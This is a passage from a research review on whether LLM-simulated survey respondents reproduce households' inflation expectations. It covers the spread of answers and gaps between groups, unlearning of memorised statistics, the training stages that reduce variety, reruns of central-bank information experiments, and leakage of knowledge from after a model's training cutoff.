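Rillo calls the simulated gaps an order of magnitude smaller than the real ones. That is true in percentage points, but the comparison is a little unfair because all gaps have to be small when the answers lie close together. It is fairer to divide each gap by the standard deviation of answers within a month. The gap between men and women is then 0.18 for real people and 0.14 for Llama, and the gap for the highest earners is 0.22 for real people and 0.16 for Llama. By this measure, Llama gets sex and income roughly right but misses education, where the real gap is 0.32 and the simulated gap is zero. Gemini shows almost no gap by sex and a small one by education.

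Extreme answers may cause most of the problem. Real respondents' average forecast is 5.9% but their median is 3.5%, and one in ten expects inflation of 15% or more. Groups with high averages probably contain more people who give such answers. A simulation that almost never produces a 15% forecast can't reproduce those averages, whatever the model associates with being a woman or leaving school early.

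A central bank that used Llama's answers to find out whose expectations are rising would conclude that college graduates and people with a high-school education expect the same inflation. In the real panel, education makes a bigger difference to expected inflation than sex or income.

### Local news as a stand-in for circumstances

Rillo used the news stories to try to give each persona some surroundings of its own, and concludes that simulating people's local information is not enough to produce the disagreement among real respondents. That is a fair reading of the results, but we can't tell how much the stories contributed, because there is no matching panel without them. Only about 90 of the 2,600 prompts lacked a story, which is too few for a comparison.

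These stories also may not have created lasting differences between personas. The program picked a new one at random every month, so a persona might receive a story about layoffs in March and one about a housing boom in April, whereas a real person in a declining town would live there in both months. Rillo's filter also let in stories that mentioned the Federal Reserve, the S&P 500 or mortgage rates, and a local station's report on an interest-rate rise is much the same in Ohio and in Oregon. Such stories would push all the personas in the same direction in the same month, which is the pattern Rillo found.

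Kuchler and Zafar (2019), in *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes*, matched real respondents' answers in the same survey to house prices in their ZIP codes. Where local prices had risen one percentage point more over the past year, people expected national house prices to rise 0.1 points more over the next year. These local experiences increased the spread of national forecasts by nearly 9%, so a simulation that reproduced the effect of local house prices perfectly would recover only a small part of the missing disagreement.

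Rillo could have used the existing simulated data to test whether personas in places with fast-rising house prices forecast more growth nationwide, as Kuchler and Zafar's result suggests they should. If local prices had risen ten points more in one city than in another, the simulated forecasts should differ by about one point. That difference would be visible, since simulated house-price forecasts spread over roughly two points within a month. Kuchler and Zafar also found that local house prices had no significant effect on people's expectations about anything else, including inflation. In a faithful simulation, local house prices should therefore affect house-price forecasts but not inflation forecasts.

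Their evidence on job loss is more relevant to personal circumstances. When the same person went from employed to unemployed, their estimate of the chance that national unemployment would rise went up by 1.44 percentage points. The average estimate was 37%. None of Rillo's personas ever lost a job, and a story about layoffs at a nearby factory is a weak substitute for that experience.

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a later simulation of households in the European Union and Japan, in which each household is permanently assigned to receive economic figures, news, or both. The model compares two undated snapshots of the economy thirty days apart, and a program adds the resulting changes to the previous month's confidence index. A permanent assignment is a more natural source of lasting differences than a random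 story. But because the method simulates only changes, the index could track reality even if no household had a stable level of confidence.

### The simulated year and the two models

Rillo's paper gives two different sets of dates for the simulated year. The graph of monthly averages covers June 2022 to June 2023, but the notes to the main tables say the simulated answers run from June 2023 to June 2024. The dates matter because Llama 3 8B's training data ends in March 2023. If the earlier dates are right, the model could have learned the inflation rate for ten of the thirteen months in training, which would help its averages follow the real ones. The later dates all fall after the training data ends, so the match would be more impressive and the news stories would be a likelier cause.

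The earlier dates are probably right. Rillo argues that knowledge of actual inflation can't explain why the personas agree so much, because they still agreed in April, May and June 2023, after the training data ended. That argument makes sense only if the simulated year ended in June 2023. The argument is reasonable, but three months just past the cutoff are a weak test, since the model could have extended the recent trend.

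The main finding holds even though the real panel covers more than eleven years and the simulated one covers a single year. The longer period includes the pandemic and the surge of inflation that followed, which should make the month matter more for real people, but the month still explains only 1.8% of the variation in their inflation forecasts. Rillo's graph of that single year also shows that real respondents disagreed with one another far more than their average moved.

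Llama 3 8B was a weak model even in 2025, so the case that the problem is general depends largely on the Gemini results. Those results come from only 70 personas, and two appendix tables disagree about them. In one table, months explain 24.9% of Gemini's inflation forecasts, while in the other, months and demographics together explain 50.4%, although demographics alone explain less than 1%. Both figures are far above the 1.8% for real respondents, so the disagreement doesn't change the conclusion.

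### Evidence from newer models and richer personas

Nobody appears to have repeated Rillo's decomposition with a model from 2026. Some newer studies change the personas instead of the model, and the most instructive one also used Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 personas from the European Social Survey, including people's personal values. The questions were about attitudes to subjects such as immigration and religion. The persona details explained about 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers, but 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. In Rillo's panel, demographics explained 0.8% of the variation in the same model's inflation forecasts.

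So the persona affected the same model's answers far too much in one study and hardly at all in the other. The most likely reason is that *Answering the persona, not the person* gave the model cues close in meaning to the questions. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers, compared with about a third for real people. Age and income have no such obvious connection with next year's prices. If this explanation is right, a pay cut written into a persona might strongly affect a simulated answer about the household's own finances but barely affect its inflation forecast, whereas real Danes changed both.

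Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, gave simulated respondents several extra modules and reran three survey experiments. These respondents did better than a model with only a prompt, but their expectations were still more alike than those of real people.

Adding a person's own past answers looks more promising. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built personas for 500 members of a long-running German household panel, which holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They tested three models on 183 questions left out of the personas. Longer personas gave better results, although the gains shrank as length increased, and a raw record of questions and answers worked better than a written summary. In the best version, the correlation between simulated and real answers across people was 0.59, so the model could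 often predict which of two people would score higher. This does not show that simulated people would hold stable forecasts for a year. Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite a large earlier test by Peng and co-authors, in which detailed personas were 74.8% accurate and personas with only fourteen demographic facts were 74.6% accurate.

The benchmark by Huang and colleagues includes a task on the New York Fed's panel that supplies much of what Rillo's prompts lacked. The model receives a respondent's inflation forecasts from the first monthly interview, along with their finances, work situation, numeracy and the inflation that has occurred since. It must then predict the person's forecasts in the twelfth interview. Since the first forecasts are in the prompt, a model could appear persistent by copying them. Its predictions should therefore be judged by whether they come closer to the real twelfth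 answer than the first forecasts do. People's inconsistency also limits any score. Even someone who knew each respondent's average forecast over the year would achieve a correlation of only about 0.6 with the answer from a single month.

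## Why simulated answers bunch together, and an attempt to undo it by retraining

Rillo's simulated respondents varied too little in their answers, and the gaps between groups were about a tenth of their real size. These are separate faults. Answers that hardly vary can't contain large gaps, but a simulation can lose most of its spread and still get every gap right.

### Two sources of spread

If we sort the people in a survey into groups, the variance of their answers splits exactly into two parts:

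> total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

In the New York Fed's panel, inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so their variance is about 125. Age, education, income and sex explain 4.1% of it, or about 5. The remaining 120 comes from differences among people who share all four characteristics.

A perfect predictor would return the true average forecast for each description. Its answers would have a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which is a fifth of the real standard deviation. But the gaps between groups would be exactly right, including the 3.6 points between college graduates and people with a high-school education.

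Llama's forecasts in Rillo's panel had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, against 2.3 for the perfect predictor, but age, education, income and sex explained only 0.7% of their variance. The spread that follows these demographics is therefore about 0.15 points, a fifteenth of the perfect predictor's.

A model that returns the most common answer instead of the average can also lose the gaps between groups. Suppose six people in a group of ten forecast 3% inflation and four forecast 5%. In a second group of ten, six forecast 3% and four forecast 15%. The averages are 3.8% and 7.8%, a gap of 4 points, but the most common answer is 3% in both groups. Real inflation forecasts also have a long upper tail, so returning the most common answer could produce both of the faults Rillo reported. Li (2025) offers a similar explanation, the "accuracy-optimization hypothesis", for why GPT-4 and Llama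 3.1 gave such uniform answers to American survey questions about abortion and immigration.

Ordinary statistical methods lose spread too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted Taiwanese voters' answers to 14 questions. A regression using only demographics kept 38% of the real standard deviation. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also used each person's answers to 28 other questions and kept 72%. Three language models given the same 28 answers kept between 67% and 85%. We should therefore expect some loss of spread from any method that makes one best guess per person, and a fair test compares a language model with such a method as well as with real people.

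In a presentation published by the European Central Bank, Goldfayn Frank (2026) asked where simulated inflation forecasts come from if the few traits in a typical persona explain so little.

### Dalloul and Pfeifer's test

Ami Dalloul and M. Pfeifer propose that the models' forecasts come from published statistics in their training text. Pfeifer describes their paper, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (2026), in Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026). They compared five language models with the New York Fed's survey, the Michigan survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which questions economists instead of households. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, all now well behind the best.

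The simulated averages were close to the real ones. In 2020, the median forecast was about 3% in both the New York Fed's survey and the simulation. But 95% of Llama's simulated respondents gave answers within a range two percentage points wide, whereas real answers that year ran from about −25% to +27%. In the real surveys, between 44% and 70% of respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, while almost no simulated respondents did.

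Dalloul and Pfeifer first tried the usual remedies. They wrote varied personas from census data and told the models that they knew nothing after June 2018 and should not look up statistics. The answers stayed in the same narrow range. They think the training text contained tables of consumer prices, news reports about the surveys and academic work that reproduced the results, so a model asked for a 2020 forecast would return the published figure for every persona.

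### How unlearning works

If memorised figures cause the bunching, removing them from the model, which is called unlearning, should restore the spread. Dalloul and Pfeifer applied two unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download and change. They tried to remove the monthly consumer price index and the published average expectations from the New York Fed and Michigan surveys, together called the forget set.

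A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Ordinary training shows it a passage, calculates a loss that is large when the model gave the actual next piece a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Gradient ascent reverses the adjustment for the forget set, so each step makes the official figure less likely. Because a loss can grow without limit, unchecked ascent would eventually damage the rest of the model. Dalloul and Pfeifer therefore also trained it in the ordinary way on a retain set of individual-level survey data. In outline, the combined objective is:

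> quantity to minimise = loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

Negative preference optimization treats the official figures as examples of bad answers. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Its standard loss is:

> (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a passage in the forget set, p₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives to it, and β controls how quickly the method weakens its push as p falls. At the start, p equals p₀ and the method pushes p down as hard as gradient ascent does. If β is 1 and p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, the push is about 18% as strong as gradient ascent's. The loss approaches zero as p does, so this method is less likely than gradient ascent to damage the model.

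### What the retraining recovered

Both methods moved many simulated answers away from the most common one, as the shares below show.

| Llama model | Gives exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimization | 37% | 43% |

Among the New York Fed's real respondents, 44% were more than three points away, so both methods matched this measure almost exactly. Retraining made the average slightly less accurate, because both retrained models forecast slightly too much inflation. Their answers were still more concentrated than the real ones.

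The two methods gave different results in a second test. Dalloul and Pfeifer used 30,000 personas to repeat an experiment that Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber had run on real households. Households forecast inflation, saw a randomly chosen fact, such as the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and then forecast again. A control group saw no fact. The model retrained with negative preference optimization again gave nearly the same forecast for every persona and, like the original Llama, made the same revisions whichever fact it received. The gradient-ascent model reproduced most of the spread in real households' first forecasts. Among 80% of its personas, four facts about past inflation and the Fed's policy also lowered forecasts by roughly as much as they had among real households.

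So two models with almost identical scores on the first test behaved very differently on the second. The share of answers far from the most common one is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will answer a differently worded survey.

The retain set also makes it hard to say why the spread returned. Dalloul and Pfeifer's models trained on this individual-level survey data while unlearning the official figures, and that training could account for some of the recovery. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that training on a small sample of human answers made simulated beliefs far more varied. Researchers would need a third model, trained on the retain set alone, to separate the effect of training from the effect of unlearning.

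### Evidence that memorised statistics are not the whole cause

Memorised statistics can explain why the simulated forecasts for 2020 cluster at 3% rather than 6%. They explain the clustering itself less convincingly, because it continued in Rillo's panel after Llama's training data ended.

Bunching is also common on questions with no official answer to remember. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, European respondents rated their own interest in politics. About 20% of the real people chose "not at all interested", but only 0.1% of the simulated ones did. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of its personas, compared with 33% of real people.

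Simulated answers bunch together even more on a World Values Survey question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that GPT-4o's answers did not vary, and that another model answered 1 for all 1,544 personas. The average among real respondents in Kenya was 3.44. This question involves no price index, and the models seem to give the socially acceptable answer whichever persona they receive.

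### Where in training the spread disappears

Developers train a chat model in several stages, and the stage at which its answers lose their spread suggests why they bunch together. Developers first train a base model to continue text from the internet and elsewhere. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of good replies to requests. After that, preference training shows it pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

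Ziaei measured the spread after each stage for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the Tulu 3 models built from it. The test used 10,000 real answers to six questions from people in twelve countries. Each persona described a person's age, country, religion and broad values in about 60 words. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones.

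| Stage | Spread relative to real people | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Preference-trained model, trained further on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Instruction tuning halved the spread of answers and barely improved accuracy, and the later general stages made little difference. This is a problem for the memorisation theory, because a model learns most of its facts in the first stage of training. If memorised statistics were enough to cause bunching, the base model's answers should bunch too. The argument would be stronger if someone had asked a base model for inflation forecasts, since Ziaei's questions were about values and trust.

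The result also conflicts with a popular theory that preference training makes answers bunch together. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews work finding that people who compare replies tend to prefer familiar ones, even when the replies are equally correct. A model trained on their choices therefore learns to give typical answers, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu that found the reverse of Ziaei's pattern, with diversity surviving instruction tuning and falling during preference training.

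The two findings may be compatible because Liu and Ziaei measured different things. Liu looked at how often repeated attempts at one question give the same answer, while Ziaei compared single answers from thousands of different personas. A model could give varied answers for one persona and still treat all personas alike.

There is more agreement that the training after the base model, taken as a whole, reduces variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked a base model, Qwen3-14B, and its instruction-tuned version 200 questions, ten times each. The base model gave an average of 9.3 different answers per question, and the tuned version gave 3.6. Those questions test factual accuracy, though, so some of the lost variety was probably just wrong answers.

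The effect also depends on the model. When Ku and colleagues removed the safety training from three models, the consequences differed greatly between model families. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that some models produce too much variety rather than too little, and that further training can correct either error.

Using a base model does not fully solve the problem. In Ziaei's test, the base model matched the real distribution of answers better than any other model, but its answers for individual people were less accurate than those of the tuned versions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that base models gave many more unusable answers and that their replies were brittle. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models predict answers better than instruction-tuned models on questions that divide people, but worse where people agree. Inflation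 forecasts vary widely between people, so base models may have an advantage there.

Instruction tuning also removed less spread in five rich Western countries than in the seven others, which included Nigeria, Brazil and China. The base model's relative spread was about 1.2 in both groups. After tuning, it was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor given these personas would keep about 0.31 of the real spread. The model trained further on survey answers kept only 0.11 of it in Nigeria, so it had lost differences between personas as well as differences among people who share one.

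### The request for a single answer

The way researchers generate answers might also cause bunching. A model's temperature controls how much chance affects its choice of words, and researchers often set it to zero, so the model always gives its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses according to the probabilities it has calculated, which should bring back variety if those probabilities are spread out.

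Low temperature mostly doesn't explain why the answers bunch together. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for the last model in the table, only 3.7% of its answers changed, and the spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51. *Answering the persona, not the person* asked GPT-5-mini, which already runs at a temperature of 1, the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the variation among real people that the personas left unexplained.

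Asking for a distribution works better. The model in the 70-to-30 experiment described earlier could state the right split, although it never produced that split when giving one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that uses this ability, called verbalized sampling. The researcher asks for several possible answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one at random. When Ziaei tried something similar with GPT-4o on the question about wife-beating, the answers became varied again, but exact accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

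That fall in accuracy is partly due to the scoring. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts yes for a random 60% of the group reproduces the split perfectly but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). On Ziaei's six questions, a model that always gave the most common answer would be right 52.6% of the time, almost exactly GPT-4o's score.

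Training can also make answers bunch together. Ziaei tried to restore the spread of a smaller model's answers by rewarding each one according to how many real people in that country gave it. A model gets the highest reward by always giving the most common answer. The model's relative spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, while its accuracy rose from 38% to 48%.

Of the possible causes of bunching, these results best support the training that follows the base model. Memorised statistics probably influence where simulated inflation forecasts cluster. Asking for one answer at a time also hides variation that some models can describe.

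### Whether the recovered spread falls on the right people

Adding noise can restore the spread. Suppose we add a random number with a standard deviation of 11 points to each of the perfect predictor's answers, which have a spread of 2.3 points. The total spread becomes 11.2 points, matching the real panel, and the group gaps stay right on average. But we can't use the simulation to identify which graduate expects 15% inflation. If the program draws new random numbers every month, simulated respondents also won't stay pessimistic for long, unlike many real people. Drawing one number per persona and keeping it for the whole year would fix that, but it would still pick the pessimists at random.

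Ziaei showed that some of the lost spread is easy to recover. Randomly replacing about 5% of the answers from the model trained on survey data with answers from a much weaker model raised the relative spread from 0.51 to 0.62. The weaker model was right only 39% of the time, so much of the added spread was probably error.

Too much spread can be just as misleading. Ku and colleagues asked three models to place Taiwanese voters on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification with China). Two gave answers more spread out than the real ones, at 1.12 and 1.24 times the real standard deviation. But the three models were right 23% of the time on average, while the random forest, which kept 69% of the spread, was right 56% of the time.

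*Answering the persona, not the person* compared each simulated respondent with the real person the persona was based on. Gemini's answers were more spread out than the real ones on six of the fifteen questions, including all three about trusting other people. Across all the questions, the correlation between a simulated answer and the matching person's answer was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. On whether children should learn obedience, the models' answers varied more from persona to persona than real people's answers varied in total.

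Dalloul and Pfeifer's gradient-ascent model fails a simpler version of this test. Its average forecast and spread were close to the real ones, but it gave the highest inflation forecasts to college graduates and the highest earners, the reverse of the real pattern. A central bank using these answers to decide whom to reassure about prices would do better with the original Llama, whose forecasts barely differ from one another and so at least would not lead it to the wrong households.

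## Central-bank inflation surveys and experiments rerun on simulated households

Simulated respondents seem to do much better on tests of how their average forecasts move than on tests of which people expect high inflation. The most favourable results come from reruns of surveys and experiments that central banks already use. If these results hold up, a central bank could test an announcement on simulated households before making it.

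### An information experiment with 200 personas

An information treatment is a fact shown to randomly chosen survey respondents to see how it changes their answers. Michael Weber and co-authors ran such an experiment in ten waves between 2018 and 2023, with 15,000 to 20,000 American households in a typical wave. Each household forecast inflation over the next year. Some were then told the past year's inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's 2% target or the Fed's own forecast, while a control group was told nothing, and everyone forecast again. The facts changed forecasts a lot when inflation was low and much less when it was high, probably because people were already paying attention to prices.

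Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, reran this experiment with GPT-4.1. They drew 200 personas from the New York Fed's survey, each specifying age, sex, marital status, education, income bracket and state, and used the same 200 in every group and wave. Each simulated respondent explained its thinking, assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation, received its fact and then gave a new forecast.

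In the experiments, the response to a fact was measured with a scaled slope. Suppose two households in the control group first forecast inflation of 2% and 6%, and then 2.5% and 4.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2, so the slope linking second forecasts to first ones is 0.5. Two treated households start from the same forecasts, learn that inflation was 2.3%, and then forecast 2.2% and 2.6%, which gives a slope of 0.1. The scaled slope is the change in the slope divided by the control group's slope, or (0.1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −0.8. A value of −1 means that households abandon their earlier forecasts in favour of the fact, and 0 means that the fact doesn't change how much they rely on those forecasts.

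Weber's finding implies that scaled slopes move towards zero as inflation rises, so their correlation with inflation should be positive. The table compares real and simulated households on this test. The last row shows whether waves with strong real responses also had strong simulated ones.

| | Past inflation | Fed's target | Fed's forecast | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of waves | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
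| Real slopes with inflation | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Simulated slopes with inflation, GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| The same, 200 new personas | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| The same, GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Simulated slopes with real slopes, GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.31 |

Every simulated correlation with inflation is positive, including those from a second model and a second set of personas. The simulated respondents reproduced the main finding of a large experiment. Their first forecasts also tracked the New York Fed's published medians, though they were about 0.7 points lower when the real figure was 4%.

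The match with real responses in the last row is weaker. With so few waves, the plausible range for each of those four correlations would reach zero or below if the waves were independent. Wu and colleagues attribute the negative figure for the Fed's forecast mainly to sampling noise in the human survey. But each human wave had thousands of households, and the simulated figures are noisy too. Drawing 200 new personas cut the correlation between inflation and the response to past inflation from 0.92 to 0.52.

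Correlations also don't measure the size of the responses. On Wu and colleagues' plots, the scaled slopes for real respondents run from about −1 to −0.2. The simulated slopes run from about −0.6 to 0 for past inflation and fall on both sides of zero for the Fed's target and forecast. A positive slope means that simulated respondents stuck more closely to their first forecasts after learning the fact than the control group did. GPT-4.1 therefore reproduced when people respond more but understated how much they respond.

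Part of the simulated response may have nothing to do with inflation. *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar 2025) reports a similar experiment with a placebo, a fact about US population growth. The placebo barely changed GPT-4.1's average forecast, but the regression results imply a scaled slope of −0.27, almost as large as the −0.32 for the past year's inflation rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slopes are −0.54 for the placebo and −0.62 for the inflation rate. Reading any extra sentence seems to make a simulated respondent rely less on its first forecast. Weber's design can't separate this effect from learning because its control group reads nothing.

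These experiments also test a different kind of response than the Danish study does, because everyone in a treatment group receives the same public fact. A model that reproduces responses to public facts may not reproduce the effect of a private event such as a pay cut.

### What the simulation saves

Wu and colleagues estimate that a simulated survey costs one thousandth as much as a standard online survey. A simulated respondent costs about 0.6 cents for the questions before and after treatment, while a person on a commercial survey platform costs $1 to $5, or 170 to 830 times as much. GPT-5 costs about ten times as much as GPT-4.1, which narrows the gap, but the simulation is still very cheap.

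In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Wu, Xi and Xie claim a larger saving for *LLM Survey Framework*, with $40 of simulated interviews replacing $150,000 to $1 million of real ones. Those figures are consistent with 6,600 simulated interviews at 0.6 cents each and 150,000 to 200,000 real ones at $1 to $5 each, so a good part of the saving comes from asking far fewer respondents.

They argue that a smaller sample is enough because the same personas appear in every group, so the groups can't differ by chance in age or income. They prove that this matching never makes an estimate less precise. But such traits explain very little of the variation in real inflation forecasts, so matching real people on them would remove little noise. A small simulated sample gives stable results mainly because simulated answers vary so little. It can give a precise estimate of GPT-4.1's answers without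 giving a precise estimate of what Americans think.

### Surveys of years already past

Wu and colleagues also extended the past-inflation treatment to 51 waves going back to 1990. The treatments using the Fed's target and forecast start later, because the Fed announced its target in 2012 and began publishing median forecasts in 2015. The simulated households' first forecasts had a correlation of 0.84 with the Michigan survey's averages. The correlation between scaled slopes and inflation was 0.61 for past inflation, 0.76 for the Fed's forecast and only 0.18 for the target, perhaps because the model already had information about the 2% target. Nobody ran the experiment on real households in the earlier years, so the simulated treatment effects for those years can't be checked.

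Simulated respondents are also easy to survey again. Those treated in the second quarter of 2018 answered every month for another year. The effect of learning past inflation had halved after three months, was no longer statistically significant after six and had disappeared after a year. The results at three and six months match those of human experiments.

The simulated respondents also gave reasons for their answers. In 2018, when inflation was low, 90% described it as normal. At the end of 2022, 68% expected high inflation to return towards normal. The share mentioning prices they had noticed themselves, such as groceries, petrol and rent, rose from 30% in 2018 to 54% at the end of 2022. But the personas contained no shopping trips or rent bills, so the model invented these experiences to fit the date. The answers show what GPT-4.1 associates with a year of high inflation, and two personas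 representing households with different rents would have no reason to differ.

### Telling a model what year it is

A simulated survey of 1990 works only if the model answers without using what it has learned about later years. Researchers call the use of later knowledge look-ahead leakage. GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, after every survey wave in the experiment.

Wu and colleagues deal with this through date-restricted prompting. They state the survey date in the prompt and tell the model not to use anything that happened later or look up official statistics. They also tell it to "answer as a typical person might", an instruction Rillo reused.

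To check that this works, they asked all 200 personas whether they knew of six major events, just before and just after each one. In August 2001, none knew of the September 11 attacks, and in October all did. The share who knew of Obama's and Trump's elections also went from 0% to 100%. A few personas knew of events too soon. In August 2008, 5% knew that Lehman Brothers had declared bankruptcy, which it did in September, and in January 2020, 5% knew of a global pandemic called COVID-19.

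Wu and colleagues explain these early answers by news coverage in the run-up to the events. That can't be right for the pandemic, because the World Health Organization named the disease only in February 2020, and in the conference slides 5% of simulated respondents already reported knowing of it in December 2019. Leakage of 5% is small, but the test was easy because its yes-or-no question named the event the model was supposed to ignore.

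Rillo used a harder test, asking models for future risks as well as a numerical forecast and requiring them to answer as if they knew of nothing after June 2019. Yet terms related to COVID-19 appeared in up to 95.6% of responses, counting the reasoning as well as the final answer. Models that write out their reasoning leaked the most information from after that date.

How much leakage this figure shows depends on which words count as pandemic-related. With a narrow list, such as the name COVID-19, every match is clearly leakage, since the name didn't exist in 2019. A broad list that included words such as "pandemic" or "virus" would overstate leakage because it would also catch a person who sensibly feared a new disease, although very few people would have named a pandemic as an economic risk that summer. The 95.6% is also the highest share, so it shows how bad leakage can get rather than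 how often it occurs.

Another argument in defense of date restriction comes from work by Leland Crane and co-authors, which Rillo describes. They asked a model to recall past economic figures and also to forecast them in the role of a professional forecaster. The recalled figures were less accurate than the forecasts, which they take as evidence that the forecasts don't come from memory. The argument has some force, but a model could remember that inflation soared in 2021 without remembering the exact figure, and that would be enough to improve its forecast.

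Both tests can be right, because a model may deny knowing about an event when asked directly and still mention it in open-ended text. But neither measures how far later knowledge changes a forecast of 3% or 4%, which matters most here. A match with published survey averages can't settle this, since those averages are probably in the training data too. Later knowledge also weakens another of Wu and colleagues' innovations, which was to give simulated respondents an inflation figure before its official release. No human survey can do this, but the figure they described as unpublished was already public when GPT-4.1 was trained.

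Rillo therefore favours requiring a model's training data to end before the period a researcher studies. Companies rarely disclose what their training data contains, so researchers can't easily check whether a model meets this requirement.

### The Bank of England's survey and an old model

Bank of England economists followed that rule in *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026). They deliberately used an old model, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. Their tests showed that the model had no information about the surge. When asked when Russia's military operation in Ukraine began, it answered February 2014.

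Anesti and colleagues also showed that leakage is hard to avoid with newer models. They asked a series of OpenAI models about current inflation without giving them any price information. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release, even among some models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021. They suspect that later training on human feedback brought in newer information. They then tried six open-weight models whose training data ended early enough, but these often ignored the instructions, picked several answers at once or gave implausible ones. Researchers who avoid leakage may therefore have to accept a weaker model.

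The Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey asks British households each quarter how prices have changed over the past year (a backcast) and how they will change in future. Anesti and colleagues tuned their method on 2,111 respondents from November 2022 and tested it on 4,472 from February 2023. Each persona included age, sex, income, housing, social class, education, work status and region. The prompt then listed recent inflation by category, which in the February test was 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and about 5% for everything else.

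The table shows gaps between groups in expected inflation over the next year, in percentage points, with the other characteristics held fixed. The simulated answers were generated at a temperature of zero.

| Group and comparison group | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Income £10,000–£19,999, compared with under £10,000 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Income £20,000–£34,999 | −0.77 | −0.73 |
| Income £35,000–£44,999 | −1.12 | −0.83 |
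| Income over £45,000 | −1.17 | −0.82 |
| Skilled working class, compared with working class | −0.92 | −0.19 |
| Lower middle class | −0.90 | −0.68 |
| Upper middle class | −1.01 | −1.19 |
| Private renters, compared with council tenants | −0.18 | −0.78 |
| Owners with a mortgage | −0.35 | −0.88 |
| Owners without a mortgage | 0.48 | −0.41 |
| Aged 25–34, compared with 16–24 | 2.35 | −0.14 |
| Aged 55–64 | 1.54 | 0.21 |

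The simulated income gaps are strikingly accurate for such an old model. All four have the right sign and are 70% to 95% of their real size. The gaps by social class are nearly as accurate, except for skilled workers. The simulated housing gaps are large and statistically significant, while the real ones are too small to distinguish from zero. Anesti and colleagues still count housing as a success, and the three groups are in the right order. The model clearly fails on age, because real people aged 25 and over expected much higher inflation than the youngest adults and the simulated ones didn't.

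For housing, the gaps between simulated groups' backcasts resemble official estimates of the gaps in inflation that those groups faced. Owners with a mortgage faced inflation about 1.5 points lower than council tenants did. Simulated owners gave backcasts 1.3 points lower than simulated tenants, but the gap between real owners and tenants was only 0.1 points. The model's answers seem to reflect the economic argument that inflation hits poorer tenants harder because they spend more of their money on food and heating. Real people's beliefs match the inflation they faced only loosely. For example, those aged 55 to 64 gave backcasts 5 points higher than the youngest adults did, although they faced slightly lower inflation.

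The simulation reproduced gaps between groups well but predicted individuals' forecasts poorly. The correlation between a simulated one-year forecast and the matching real person's forecast was 0.05. Simulated forecasts had a spread of 2.1 points, against 4.8 for real ones. Personal characteristics explained 14% of the variation in simulated forecasts but only 3% in real ones, so the simulated people were more typical of their groups than real people are.

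Raising the temperature to 1.5 brought the spread of simulated backcasts to 5.0 points, close to the 4.9 points among real households. Part of the extra spread came from simulated households that reported falling prices, even though they had just read that food prices had risen 17% and energy prices 88%. The correlation between simulated and real individuals' backcasts fell to about zero.

### Food prices and unexplained kinks

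Anesti and colleagues also changed the price information in small steps to see how the simulated backcasts responded. Food and restaurants make up 17% of household spending in the official index, so a one-point rise in their inflation should add 0.17 points to overall inflation. It added 0.68 points to the simulated backcast, four times as much. Energy counted for about three and a half times its share of spending, and everything else for almost exactly its share.

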